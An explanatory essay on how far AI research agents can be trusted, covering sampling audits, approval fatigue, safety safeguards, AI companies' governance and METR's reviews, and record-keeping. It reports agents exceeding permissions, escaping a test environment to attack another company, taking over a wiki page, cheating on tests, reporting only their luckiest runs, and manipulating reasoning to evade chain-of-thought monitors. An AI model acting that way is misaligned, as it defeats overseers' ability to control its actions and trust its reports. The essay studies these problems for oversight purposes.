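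The essay also proposes a way to find out how much help an agent needs. Testers first run it alone on a set of tasks. If it misses the required score, they add approvals, then consultation, then closer collaboration, until it passes. An outside body could issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level of autonomy at which the agent may work. The certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and surroundings, and the developer would have to renew it whenever any of these changed. A laboratory could learn from the certificate how much human involvement the agent needs to reach a given score, but it would still have to find the errors that remain.

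Some developers have given research agents high autonomy without such evidence. Ding and colleagues classified nine systems as closed-loop, the highest level of autonomy in their survey. In seven, the check inside the loop was a mechanical rerun. The developers of an eighth claimed a check that no outsider had confirmed. Only the ninth system had an externally validated check, and that system predates language-model agents. The survey's two coders agreed less often about autonomy than about simpler matters such as whether code was available, so the exact split is uncertain.

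*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes a similar ladder with four stages. An agent moves up by demonstrating reliability, and its operators can move it back down. Cheng and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that answers customers' emails, but they have not tested it or said how much reliability each step requires.

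### A rule that works in both directions

Gusev and Bernal Neira propose a more definite rule. Agents take over judging a kind of result once audits show that they do no worse than people, and people resume judging it if a later audit shows otherwise. The audits must use the field's own results and the current model, and the field publishes the evidence for each change, naming the model and the date.

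Some judgments, such as whether a result is important, have no right answer to audit against. Gusev and Bernal Neira would compare those judgments with what happened later, such as whether other researchers used or replicated the result. They would demand more evidence where a mistake would be harmful or hard to reverse. A field may also keep people in charge of work that agents judge as well as people do, perhaps because someone needs to understand the work, but the field should then say that this is a policy and give the reason.

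The rule has the advantage of basing decisions on evidence, including decisions against the agent. Its weakness is that a field must audit people as well as agents before applying the rule. Moving work back also requires enough people who can still do it, and a field may not have them after leaving a task to agents for several years.

### How many results to check

The audits in this rule are sampling audits, in which experts inspect a random sample of the results that agents have accepted and use it to estimate the error rate of all of them. The pharmacologist can do the same with her table of trials. If a share *p* of the entries is wrong and she draws *n* of them at random, the chance that she finds no errors is

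(1 − p)ⁿ

She wants a sample large enough that a clean result would be unlikely if the error rate were too high. At an error rate of 5%, the chance of drawing 59 entries with no errors is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

or just under 5%. If she checks 59 entries and finds nothing wrong, she can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. Getting the limit down to 1% takes 299 clean entries, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is also just under 0.05.

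If she finds one mistake among the 299 entries, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%. An audit designed to allow one error and still show a rate below 1% needs 473 entries. Good agents will often fail the 299-entry audit, which allows no errors. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass only about 22% of the time.

Looking up an entry takes her perhaps ten minutes, so 59 entries take about ten hours and 299 take about fifty. That is time well spent if the agent will go on to copy out ten thousand entries, but sampling is less practical for whole papers. At three working days each, checking 59 papers would take 177 working days, longer than Gusev and Bernal Neira would need to review all 53 items that their agents produced. Sampling saves work only when there are many results of the same kind and each is fairly quick to check, which is another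 reason to audit claims instead of papers.

The calculation assumes a single audit of a random sample. The numbers above don't apply if she checks the entries that come up first or look interesting, or if she repeats the audit until it comes out well. An agent with an error rate of 5% has only a 4.8% chance of passing one audit of 59 entries, but about a 39% chance of passing at least one of ten such audits. Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest sequential designs, in which the auditor can decide after each entry whether to continue, and the calculation accounts for those decisions.

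It also assumes that the auditor notices every error in the sample. This is reasonable when she is comparing a number with a table, but not when she is checking a full manuscript, where human reviewers miss most planted errors. If an auditor finds 30% of errors, a clean sample of 299 shows only that the true rate is below about 3.3%. She would need almost 1,000 clean results to lower that limit to 1%. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* describes the extreme case, in which AI systems produce findings too complex for any person to understand or verify. No human auditor could then supply the right answers, and the field would have to depend on mechanical checks or on whether the findings worked in practice.

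Finally, the sample describes the entries it came from, and it predicts future ones only if the model, the prompt and the papers don't change.

Because they do change, the pharmacologist also needs a rule for withdrawing trust, and she should write it down before she needs it. She might check 100 random entries a month and return to full checking if she finds four or more errors. If the true error rate stays at 1%, this rule will give a false alarm in about 2% of months. If the rate jumps to 5%, she has about a 74% chance of noticing in the first month. A threshold of two errors would catch the jump sooner, but it would also send her back to full checking about one month in four when the error rate was still 1%.

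### Calibrated trust or habit?

People often extend trust without an audit. Claude Code originally asked users to approve each action unless they changed the setting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

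Anthropic suggests that users, as they gain experience, stop approving every step and instead watch the work and intervene when something goes wrong. That would be a sensible way to supervise, but their behavior could have other explanations. The company says that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and that the default setting pushes newcomers toward approving each step. Users who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, and they may have been more trusting from the start.

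The interruptions also don't show that users were catching mistakes, because users interrupted for several reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections, at 32%. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. To know whether users relied on the agent appropriately, someone would have to compare the turns they interrupted with the turns that had gone wrong.

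Two other findings in the study give mixed evidence on whether people adjust their supervision appropriately. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. We would expect this pattern if trust followed evidence, although Claude judged the successes. Among outside customers, a person was involved in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. If people matched their attention to the difficulty of the work, they would be more involved in the complex tasks.

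Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave much stronger evidence that users approve individual actions out of habit. Users approved 97% of permission prompts. To test how carefully people read them, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

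An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved and let through only 6 that they had stopped. Anthropic then made the classifier the default for most individual and team plans, which return to manual approval if it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The company compared people and a machine on the same task and gave the task to the one that did better, which is close to the rule that Gusev and Bernal Neira propose.

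The gap is so wide that two objections are unlikely to explain all of it. Anthropic had a reason to want this result, because it sells the product and users get more done with it when they are interrupted less. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a researcher with real data. The comparison covers dangerous commands and does not test whether a statistical analysis is right.

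An experienced user who turns off the prompts is therefore probably giving up very little protection. It is less clear what she gains by watching the agent instead, because neither study measured how many of the agent's mistakes the watchers caught. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests they read plans more carefully than prompts, but the rejection rate can't show whether they rejected the bad plans.

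Software is also an easy case because, as Anthropic points out, users can test code and compare versions before release. The company expects people to hand over control more slowly or differently where checking a result takes the same expertise as producing it, as in much of science.

### Where a good record can mislead

Even a careful audit covers only past work, and the next task may be harder. Suppose that 280 of the 299 trials in the pharmacologist's sample report side effects in tables, and 19 report them only in graphs. If the audit finds no errors, the overall error rate can be put below 1%, but the rate for graphs only below about 15%, because there are just 19 of them. If her next project consists mostly of older trials with graphs, the record is nearly useless. She can avoid this by auditing tables and graphs separately, with at least 59 of each, but only if she knows in advance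 what makes an entry hard. She may not know, since Gusev and Bernal Neira observe that agents can be strong at one task and weak at a neighboring one. People also tend to give an agent more ambitious work once they trust it, and the old record may not cover that work.

Rare, severe errors are harder to detect by sampling. If one result in 1,000 contains a disastrous mistake, a random sample of 299 will miss all such mistakes about 74% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes 2,995 results with no such mistake, and for some kinds of harm one in 1,000 would be far too many. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

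No reasonable amount of sampling can solve this, so protection has to come from limiting what the agent can do. A laboratory can require a person's approval before any irreversible action, however good the agent's record. Few approvals may be needed. In Anthropic's February study, only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions appeared to be irreversible. A model classified those actions, which were mostly office and software work, and the share would be higher in a laboratory whose experiments use up physical samples. But people are more likely to read approval requests if they see a few a week rather than hundreds a day.

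Models may also change faster than anyone can audit them. The two models that led Epoch AI's test of everyday research work in October 2026 both had successors by November. The pharmacologist can, reluctantly, repeat a fifty-hour audit for each new model. A field that needs 177 working days to audit 59 papers will finish long after the model has gone out of use. Researchers could keep the old version and forgo a better one, or they could run a shorter audit. The Knight Institute essay proposes faster certificate renewal after a minor update, and it seems too strict to audit a new version as if nothing were known about it. Still, a model that is better on average may be worse at the one task the pharmacologist needs, so some new sample of its work is necessary.

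An agent might also behave better during an audit than in ordinary work. In Vaid's experiments, more agents cheated after an announcement that passing the visible tests would be enough, which shows that what agents learn about the checking can change what they do. This is mainly a problem for examinations held before an agent starts work, including the tests behind an autonomy certificate. A random sample drawn afterwards from finished work is much less vulnerable, because the agent can't know which results someone will check. To keep the agent from knowing, the pharmacologist should not use a special prompt or a separate folder for the entries she plans to audit.

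### Safeguards before autonomy

All of this assumes an honest user who wants correct results. In *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy*, Tang, Jin and colleagues (2024) consider the harm an agent could do, whether its user intends it or nobody foresaw it. They argue that developers should prioritize protecting people and the environment over making agents more powerful. *Nature Communications* published a revised version in 2025 as *Risks of AI scientists*.

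A user who wants a dangerous chemical can ask an agent for it directly, or can split the job into harmless-looking parts and combine them later. An agent with a legitimate goal can also follow every step of a synthesis correctly and still release a toxic gas that an experienced chemist would have expected. Tang and colleagues propose three kinds of protection. First, people who build or use such agents would need training and a license, and their usage logs would be audited regularly. Second, developers would train the agents to recognize risks. Third, controls would govern how agents use instruments and software, and feedback from the laboratory would let an agent tell when something is going wrong.

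The paper is a perspective and tests none of these measures, but its argument exposes a gap in graded trust. An audit of ordinary work can't show what an agent would do for a malicious user, because the sample doesn't include that user's requests. A thousand correct literature tables are no evidence that the agent would refuse to help make a poison. Licenses and log audits are also limited, because they only reach people who use systems that require them. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that a field can control which results it accepts but not what someone produces elsewhere with the same models.

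Later work has taken up the technical side of the proposal. A 2025 system called SafeScientist added four defenses to a research agent and came with a set of safety tests. It checked each stage of the research with a separate filter, so it could miss a dangerous job that a user had divided into harmless-looking parts. *SciTrace* (2026) builds on SafeScientist by carrying warning signs from one stage to the next and consulting its earlier safety checks before allowing a new action.

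The need for such defenses may be growing as agents do more on their own. *SciHazard* (2026) tested leading models on requests for dangerous help in 12 scientific disciplines. Harmfulness scores rose by more than 32% in agents built for deep research, which search and read at length before they answer. An AI judge assigned the scores, but its ratings matched experts' ratings much more closely than those of earlier automatic methods.

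The safeguards an agent needs before it starts work depend on what it can access. An agent that copies numbers from published trials can start immediately and build a track record as it works. If a pharmacologist connects the same model to a machine that synthesizes drugs, limits on what the agent may make must be in place before its first run, when it has no track record.

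## How do AI companies govern the agents that do their own research?

If another laboratory doubts the pharmacologist's result, it can collect its own patient records and repeat the study. Outsiders can rarely repeat an AI company's research on its own models, because the best models are often unreleased, the training methods are secret, and few other organizations have enough computing power.

The agents also help to build the systems that will replace them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, warns that AI systems used heavily inside AI companies could manipulate the training of their successors and the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. Unlike a fault in a drug study, a fault in this kind of research could end up in the next agent.

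Anthropic also judges its own safeguards. Its chief executive and one designated officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, then inform the board and a separate trust. The board and the trust have to approve the assessment only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on risks that other developers are creating anyway. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that facts about AI and its risks come mainly from the companies, and that the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves.

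### OpenAI's research intern

In the fall of 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and on September 6, 2026, it announced that it had one. OpenAI uses the term for a system that people direct and that can finish clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would keep a skilled researcher busy for several days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined the term and judged its own success.

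OpenAI's figure of 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work measures how long agents ran. Before June, agents ran for less total time than humans worked. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) incorrectly describes the figure as three days of research output, since an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds a workday to the total.

Other signs suggest that the agents are useful. Researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although they also had more computing power. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise less than these numbers, because work that agents can't do becomes the bottleneck.

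The company says that its staff still choose the priorities, pick the results worth following up and have the final say on scaling, pausing or deploying a system. These are the most important decisions, but they depend on what the agents report. Suppose an agent reports that deleting duplicate documents improves a model's arithmetic by two points, and a person has to decide whether to do this for the next large model. If the agent reported only the luckiest of forty runs, as agents have done in tests, that person will be deciding based on false information.

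### A model that exceeded its permissions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the company withdrew an agent its own staff had been using and then brought it back. The agent ran on an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that this model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

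OpenAI first used the model internally, on a limited basis and under monitoring. During that time, it sometimes exceeded its permissions to finish a task. Earlier models had usually stopped at a restriction and returned to the user, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behavior, and checking actions one at a time was not enough either.

OpenAI then paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It found that when the model did better on these tests, it also behaved more safely in real use. The incidents happened partly because the model tended to lose track of its instructions during long runs, so the company trained it to remember them. OpenAI also built a monitor that follows the whole trajectory and can pause a session. The user then reviews what happened and decides whether the agent may continue.

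To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged the misses minor. It then restored limited access and several weeks later reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

This is graded trust in practice, including the withdrawal. But OpenAI chose the situations, rated the severity of the misses and published no detection rate. The replays also came from the kind of incident that had shaped the safeguards, so they are weak evidence of how the safeguards would handle new kinds of misbehavior. A report of no serious circumvention is reliable only to the extent that the monitoring would have detected it.

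Monitoring may also be getting harder. Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned in September that this method is losing its value. According to Kahn, Pachocki wrote that advanced models such as GPT-6 Astra can manipulate their written reasoning, and that models can sometimes complete multi-step tasks without writing any. A monitor can still follow the agent's actions, but it has less evidence of what the agent was trying to do.

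### Where the computing power went

OpenAI published its account of the restored model on July 20. The same day, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service it used for training. OpenAI doesn't connect the two events, so it is unclear whether the new safeguards had failed or had never covered the agents involved.

The company soon restored the service with many more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It said the pause was a response to an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Some research continued under stronger controls. Until August 6, most of the computing power for Astra-class models went to testing the new safety and security measures.

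On August 7, OpenAI restricted Astra again, this time because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical abilities in cyberattacks. Staff could now run it only in more secure research environments. Over the next week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while computing power for other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the drop.

These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the processors in the workloads that OpenAI analyzed. Of every 100 processors, the number used by Astra-class models fell from about 25 to 10, while the number used by other models rose from about 75 to 88, so around 98 were still in use. OpenAI says this fits its researchers' reports that they found other work for the processors.

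The shift in computing power shows that a company can pause one model and continue its research at almost the same scale. This does not mean that the August restriction failed, since it was meant to secure one model. A pause meant to give safety research time to catch up would also have to control how the company uses the idle processors.

### Putting agents to work on alignment

Companies also use agents to make models safer. In an August 2026 study, Anthropic had Claude look for ways to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Working on one failure at a time, Claude searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model and used the result to improve the next attempt.

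The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed. A method that raises a model's score on an honesty test from 60% to 94% closes 34 of the 40 missing points, or 85% of the gap. Claude averaged 85% on deception, and its results across the ten failures ranged from 26% to 96%. The best methods also worked on tests Claude had not seen during the research and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

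Anthropic chose these failures because benchmarks for them already existed. Success in alignment research is usually very hard to measure, and an agent can't improve by trial and error without a score. The choice also meant that the agent didn't have to decide which research was worth doing, a judgment on which even the best model in *TASTE* was not clearly better than chance. The disadvantage is that an agent may game the score, as Anthropic had learned from its earlier study of weak models teaching strong ones.

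This time, a monitoring agent read every proposed method before Claude could run it. It blocked methods that would damage the model's general abilities or simply train the model to copy Claude's own behavior. Afterwards, Claude Opus 4.8 searched about 1,600 transcripts for cheating and found attempts in 39, or 2.4%. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that this search found most of them, because Opus 4.8's own attempts at misbehavior still tend to show up in its reasoning. That may not hold for newer models if Pachocki is right about them.

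Anthropic also gave 28 human safety researchers up to eight hours to propose methods. Six of them worked on deception, and their methods closed an average of 20% of the gap, far less than Claude's. However, the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while Claude made more than 150 attempts in a single run. Claude's best method for deception was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Anthropic concludes that agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

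In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Its best method used just over 2,000 training examples.

A company under pressure to move fast could easily be tempted to replace a long process with one that needs so few resources. Anthropic cautions that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and that a method could damage abilities nobody tested. The researchers also did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

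### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for when AI research becomes dangerously automated. The company reaches it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. The company also reaches the threshold if it observes or expects a "dramatic acceleration" in which AI capabilities improve at twice the normal rate.

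To see what doubling means here, suppose that in a normal year a company triples its computing power and makes its algorithms three times as efficient. Together, these multiply its effective scale by

3 × 3 = 9

Two normal years would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81. If the company gets that 81-fold increase in one year, the rate of progress has doubled. Doubling the researchers' productivity might not achieve this, because twice as much work does not necessarily produce twice as much progress.

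Progress must also be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the best sustained rate it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. In July 2026, Anthropic added that the threshold is not met if AI is only making up for a slowdown from other causes. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it revised the definition twice between April and July.

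Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. An earlier version of the policy would have halted training at certain thresholds unless the company could be sure the AI was safe, but Anthropic dropped that pledge in 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic now plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and worrying behavior by people or AI systems. It also promises ambitious security research, systematic alignment tests of its models, and public reports on the results with outside review.

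The policy recommends much more for the industry as a whole. For example, a developer past this threshold should be able to argue convincingly that even a malicious employee with full access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. The controls would have to apply to the chief executive too. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting these recommendations on its own.

### METR's assessment

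Outside reviewers have been checking Anthropic's claims about automated research since early 2026. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey about model use, and METR criticized the survey's sample size and question framing.

The next risk report came out in August. It disclosed that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The public version also said that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two, and that the company considered it plausible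 that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but it did not show how close the company was to its own threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models in use on July 15 were low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) points out that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

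METR published this review on November 5 alongside a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

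Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

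METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If so, progress would still have sped up by about a fifth without it. A threshold of two lies well inside the confidence interval, so we can't tell from these data whether Anthropic has crossed it. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had crossed it, judging by the report and the wording of the policy.

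The public can't examine most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could share its overall conclusions, disclose that redactions existed and say whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the hidden evidence was open to more than one interpretation. Readers therefore have a second opinion from people who saw the data, which is far better than the company's word alone, but they can't check the reasoning behind it.

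### A threshold met by expectation

Zinner compared three versions of the prospectus that Anthropic filed while preparing to go public. On October 26, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently" meet its threshold. On November 10, five days after METR's reports, it said that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

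The day before, Anthropic had said in its documentation for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold. The two statements can both be true, because this one is about a single model and the other is about the company's direction.

Companies have a good reason to let expectations count, because benchmark scores show how productive research was some months ago, and a company that waits for them will act late. But expectations are harder for outsiders to check. METR could not publish some of the material it saw, including forecasts for future models, and Anthropic did not specify in the filing which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects. Anthropic disclosed the news in a document that US securities law requires to protect investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

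### Google DeepMind and the law

Google DeepMind has its own voluntary policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, but does not appear to have published an account of its internal research agents comparable to OpenAI's. METR has provided some outside scrutiny through a pilot with Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risks from agents used inside those companies.

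Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to private information about how its staff used them. The pilot's main conclusion, summarized in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without people knowing. The companies withheld little that mattered to the findings, in contrast to Anthropic's later redactions. The pilot did not cover how fast AI was accelerating research.

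California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to give state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are not released to the public. The law does not require a company to publish how much of its research is done by agents or how quickly that research is accelerating. OpenAI and Anthropic have been releasing this information voluntarily.

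### Voluntary disclosure or binding rules?

Supporters of the voluntary approach argue that nobody yet knows what a good rule would require. Anthropic has rewritten its own threshold repeatedly, and METR's estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. A legislature that had set a number two years ago would probably have chosen the wrong measure. Companies and assessors can change their methods in weeks, and a company may show more to a trusted reviewer than to an inspector it fears.

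Anthropic also argues against binding itself to stop while its competitors continue. It says that if careful developers pause and others do not, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. In September, during METR's study, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company will accept outside evaluators in its offices but insists that other measures to slow development must apply to everyone.

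The voluntary approach has produced real scrutiny. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which had given it access, and Anthropic changed its position within days, although the timing doesn't prove that METR was the reason. Anthropic's policy also requires it to show unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version is misleading.

Supporters of binding rules reply that the public gets this information only while companies choose to provide it. A company can decline to take part, redact the crucial evidence or rewrite a promise, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. It can also say nothing about an incident. In September, Kahn reported evidence that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had not disclosed it.

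Much of this case comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI says that it and its competitors should be required to publicly track how close they are to AI that improves itself. Pachocki wants the companies' safety frameworks to become mandatory and to be enforced by outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies. Anthropic's policy says that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. The argument that no company can risk slowing down alone also supports a rule that covers them all.

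The two sides disagree more about limits than about disclosure. A rule that stops research at a certain rate of acceleration needs a reliable way to measure that rate, which does not exist yet. Lawmakers could already require companies to report serious incidents or to let qualified assessors see internal data, because neither duty depends on that measurement. Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that competitors could use the information, which justifies withholding it from the public but not from a regulator. Mowshowitz wants Congress to go further and subpoena the full report. Either way, the government would need people who can interpret the evidence and keep it secure. METR's staff needed eleven weeks inside one company to reach an estimate, which they still call highly uncertain.

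## What should be recorded about an agent's work?

METR could question Anthropic's staff and examine the company's internal data, but someone who doubts an ordinary paper usually has only the paper and whatever its authors kept and released. Suppose the pharmacologist publishes her finding that the new blood-pressure drug raises the risk of dizziness by two percentage points in patients under 65 and by four points in older patients. A statistician at another hospital finds no such difference among his own patients. His patients may differ from hers, or one of the analyses may be wrong. How much he can find out depends on what she recorded while the agent was working.

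### What each record lets a checker do

The statistician can rerun the analysis with her code and data and see whether he gets the published numbers. He also needs to know which software versions she used, since a newer version might treat missing values differently. If any step involves chance, such as drawing random samples of patients to estimate the uncertainty, he needs the random seed, the number a computer starts from when it generates a "random" sequence. With the same seed and software he should get the same digits, so a different answer points to a change in the code or the data.

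He can use the exact version of the model to work out which known weaknesses to look for and whether an earlier audit of the agent applies to this work. A product name is not enough, because a company can change the model behind it. He can see from the prompts what the pharmacologist asked for. An agent told to "show that dizziness increases with age" may search less fairly than one told to find out whether it does. Even trivial changes to a prompt can matter. Ding and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which changing a prompt's formatting moved scores by up to 76 points.

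The record should also include any notes an agent carries from one project to the next. Ding and colleagues point out that an agent may reuse a stored fact that is no longer true or a summary that has lost an important qualification.

He needs the source and version of any data, and the name of the person who approved adding it to the project. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal that applies principles from computer science to research, gives the example of an assistant who obtains extra company data from a provider. Unless someone checks the data then, they become part of the project as soon as someone copies them in. In the drug study, a list of the files the agent opened, with times, would also show whether it saw any patient data before the pharmacologist finalized the plan.

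The execution trace shows the order in which things happened, including any definitions of dizziness that the agent tried and dropped. It helps if the pharmacologist also states the number of attempts and the rule for choosing the reported one, so that he can compare her statement with the trace instead of working both out from thousands of lines.

A record of the literature search should include the databases, search terms and date, and any papers the agent could not open. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that calling a result new means only that nobody found it in the literature they could reach at the time. With this record, the statistician can look in the places the agent missed.

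Finally, a list of human interventions shows how much of the work the agent did by itself, which affects how far anyone should trust it with the next job. If the pharmacologist corrected the agent five times, the good result shows what the two can do together, and another hospital that runs the agent unattended may get worse results.

### What developers release

Ding and colleagues' August 2026 survey measured how many of these records the developers of research agents make public. The researchers searched for work published between 2023 and June 2026 and added a few older systems for comparison. They screened 125 candidates down to 35, and one coder read 26 of those in full, including the appendices and any released code. One of the 26 was a study and another was a position paper, which left 24 runnable systems.

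The survey found that developers had released code for 83% of systems, prompts for 71%, and random seeds or traces for 38%. They had disclosed how they selected the reported result for 67%. Only 38% of systems had any reported method for checking that a result was new, and no developer reported independent evidence that their novelty check worked.

To test how repeatable these judgments were, a second coder classified ten of the systems without seeing the first coder's answers. The two agreed 90% of the time about released materials, but only 60% about novelty checks, 60% about the selection of results, and 50% about autonomy. The second coder read only the abstracts, which rarely mention seeds or prompts, so missing information may explain some of the disagreement. Because the second coder didn't read the full papers, the comparison also can't confirm that the first coder read them correctly.

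With 24 systems, a single wrong classification changes a rate by about four percentage points. Eleven more systems released code than released seeds or traces, so a few mistakes would not close that gap. The figure for novelty checks is less certain. The 83% for code may also overstate how many systems released usable code, because the researchers did not test whether the code ran. They cite an attempt to replicate eighteen published studies of language models, which did not fully reproduce any of the studies it could run.

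The survey ends with a checklist for reviewers. Each item targets a particular way in which a research agent's paper can mislead.

| What to report | Failure it can expose | Minimum evidence | Systems that reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points where people stepped in | Hidden human work | A list of those points | 88% |
| Code | A run nobody can reproduce | A repository that runs | 83% |
| Number of attempts and selection rule | A result picked afterwards from many | The number and the rule | 67% |
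| Random seeds or execution traces | A run nobody can reproduce | Material that allows a rerun | 38% |
| How novelty was checked | An old result presented as new | The method and an independent check of a sample | 38% |
| Source and strength of the baseline | A comparison with a weak rival | Where the rival method came from and how much tuning it got | Not measured |
| Independence of the reviewer | A system that approves its own work | A reviewer separate from the system that produced the result | Not measured |
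| Hypotheses registered in advance | A biased choice of problem | A dated registration | Not measured |

The checklist sets a higher standard than the survey used for its counts. A repository link is enough only if the repository includes the scripts, data and software environment needed to rerun the result. A trace must contain the seed, prompts, tool calls, model and outputs, so screenshots or selected excerpts don't qualify.

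The checklist has a line for how much tuning the rival method received, but it lacks a useful one for how much computing the agent used, even though the survey argues that cost is part of the claim. Unless a paper reports both, a reader can't tell whether a better method or a larger budget produced the improvement.

### The decision record

Even a complete trace may not explain why the pharmacologist accepted one suggestion and rejected another. Trattner (2026) argues in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, a perspective in *PLOS Biology*, that journals ask researchers whether they used AI but not which choices it shaped. AI systems now help researchers decide what to study, so these choices can begin before any data exist. Trattner, an information scientist at the University of Bergen, wants researchers to keep a short record of these choices as they work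 so that others can check them.

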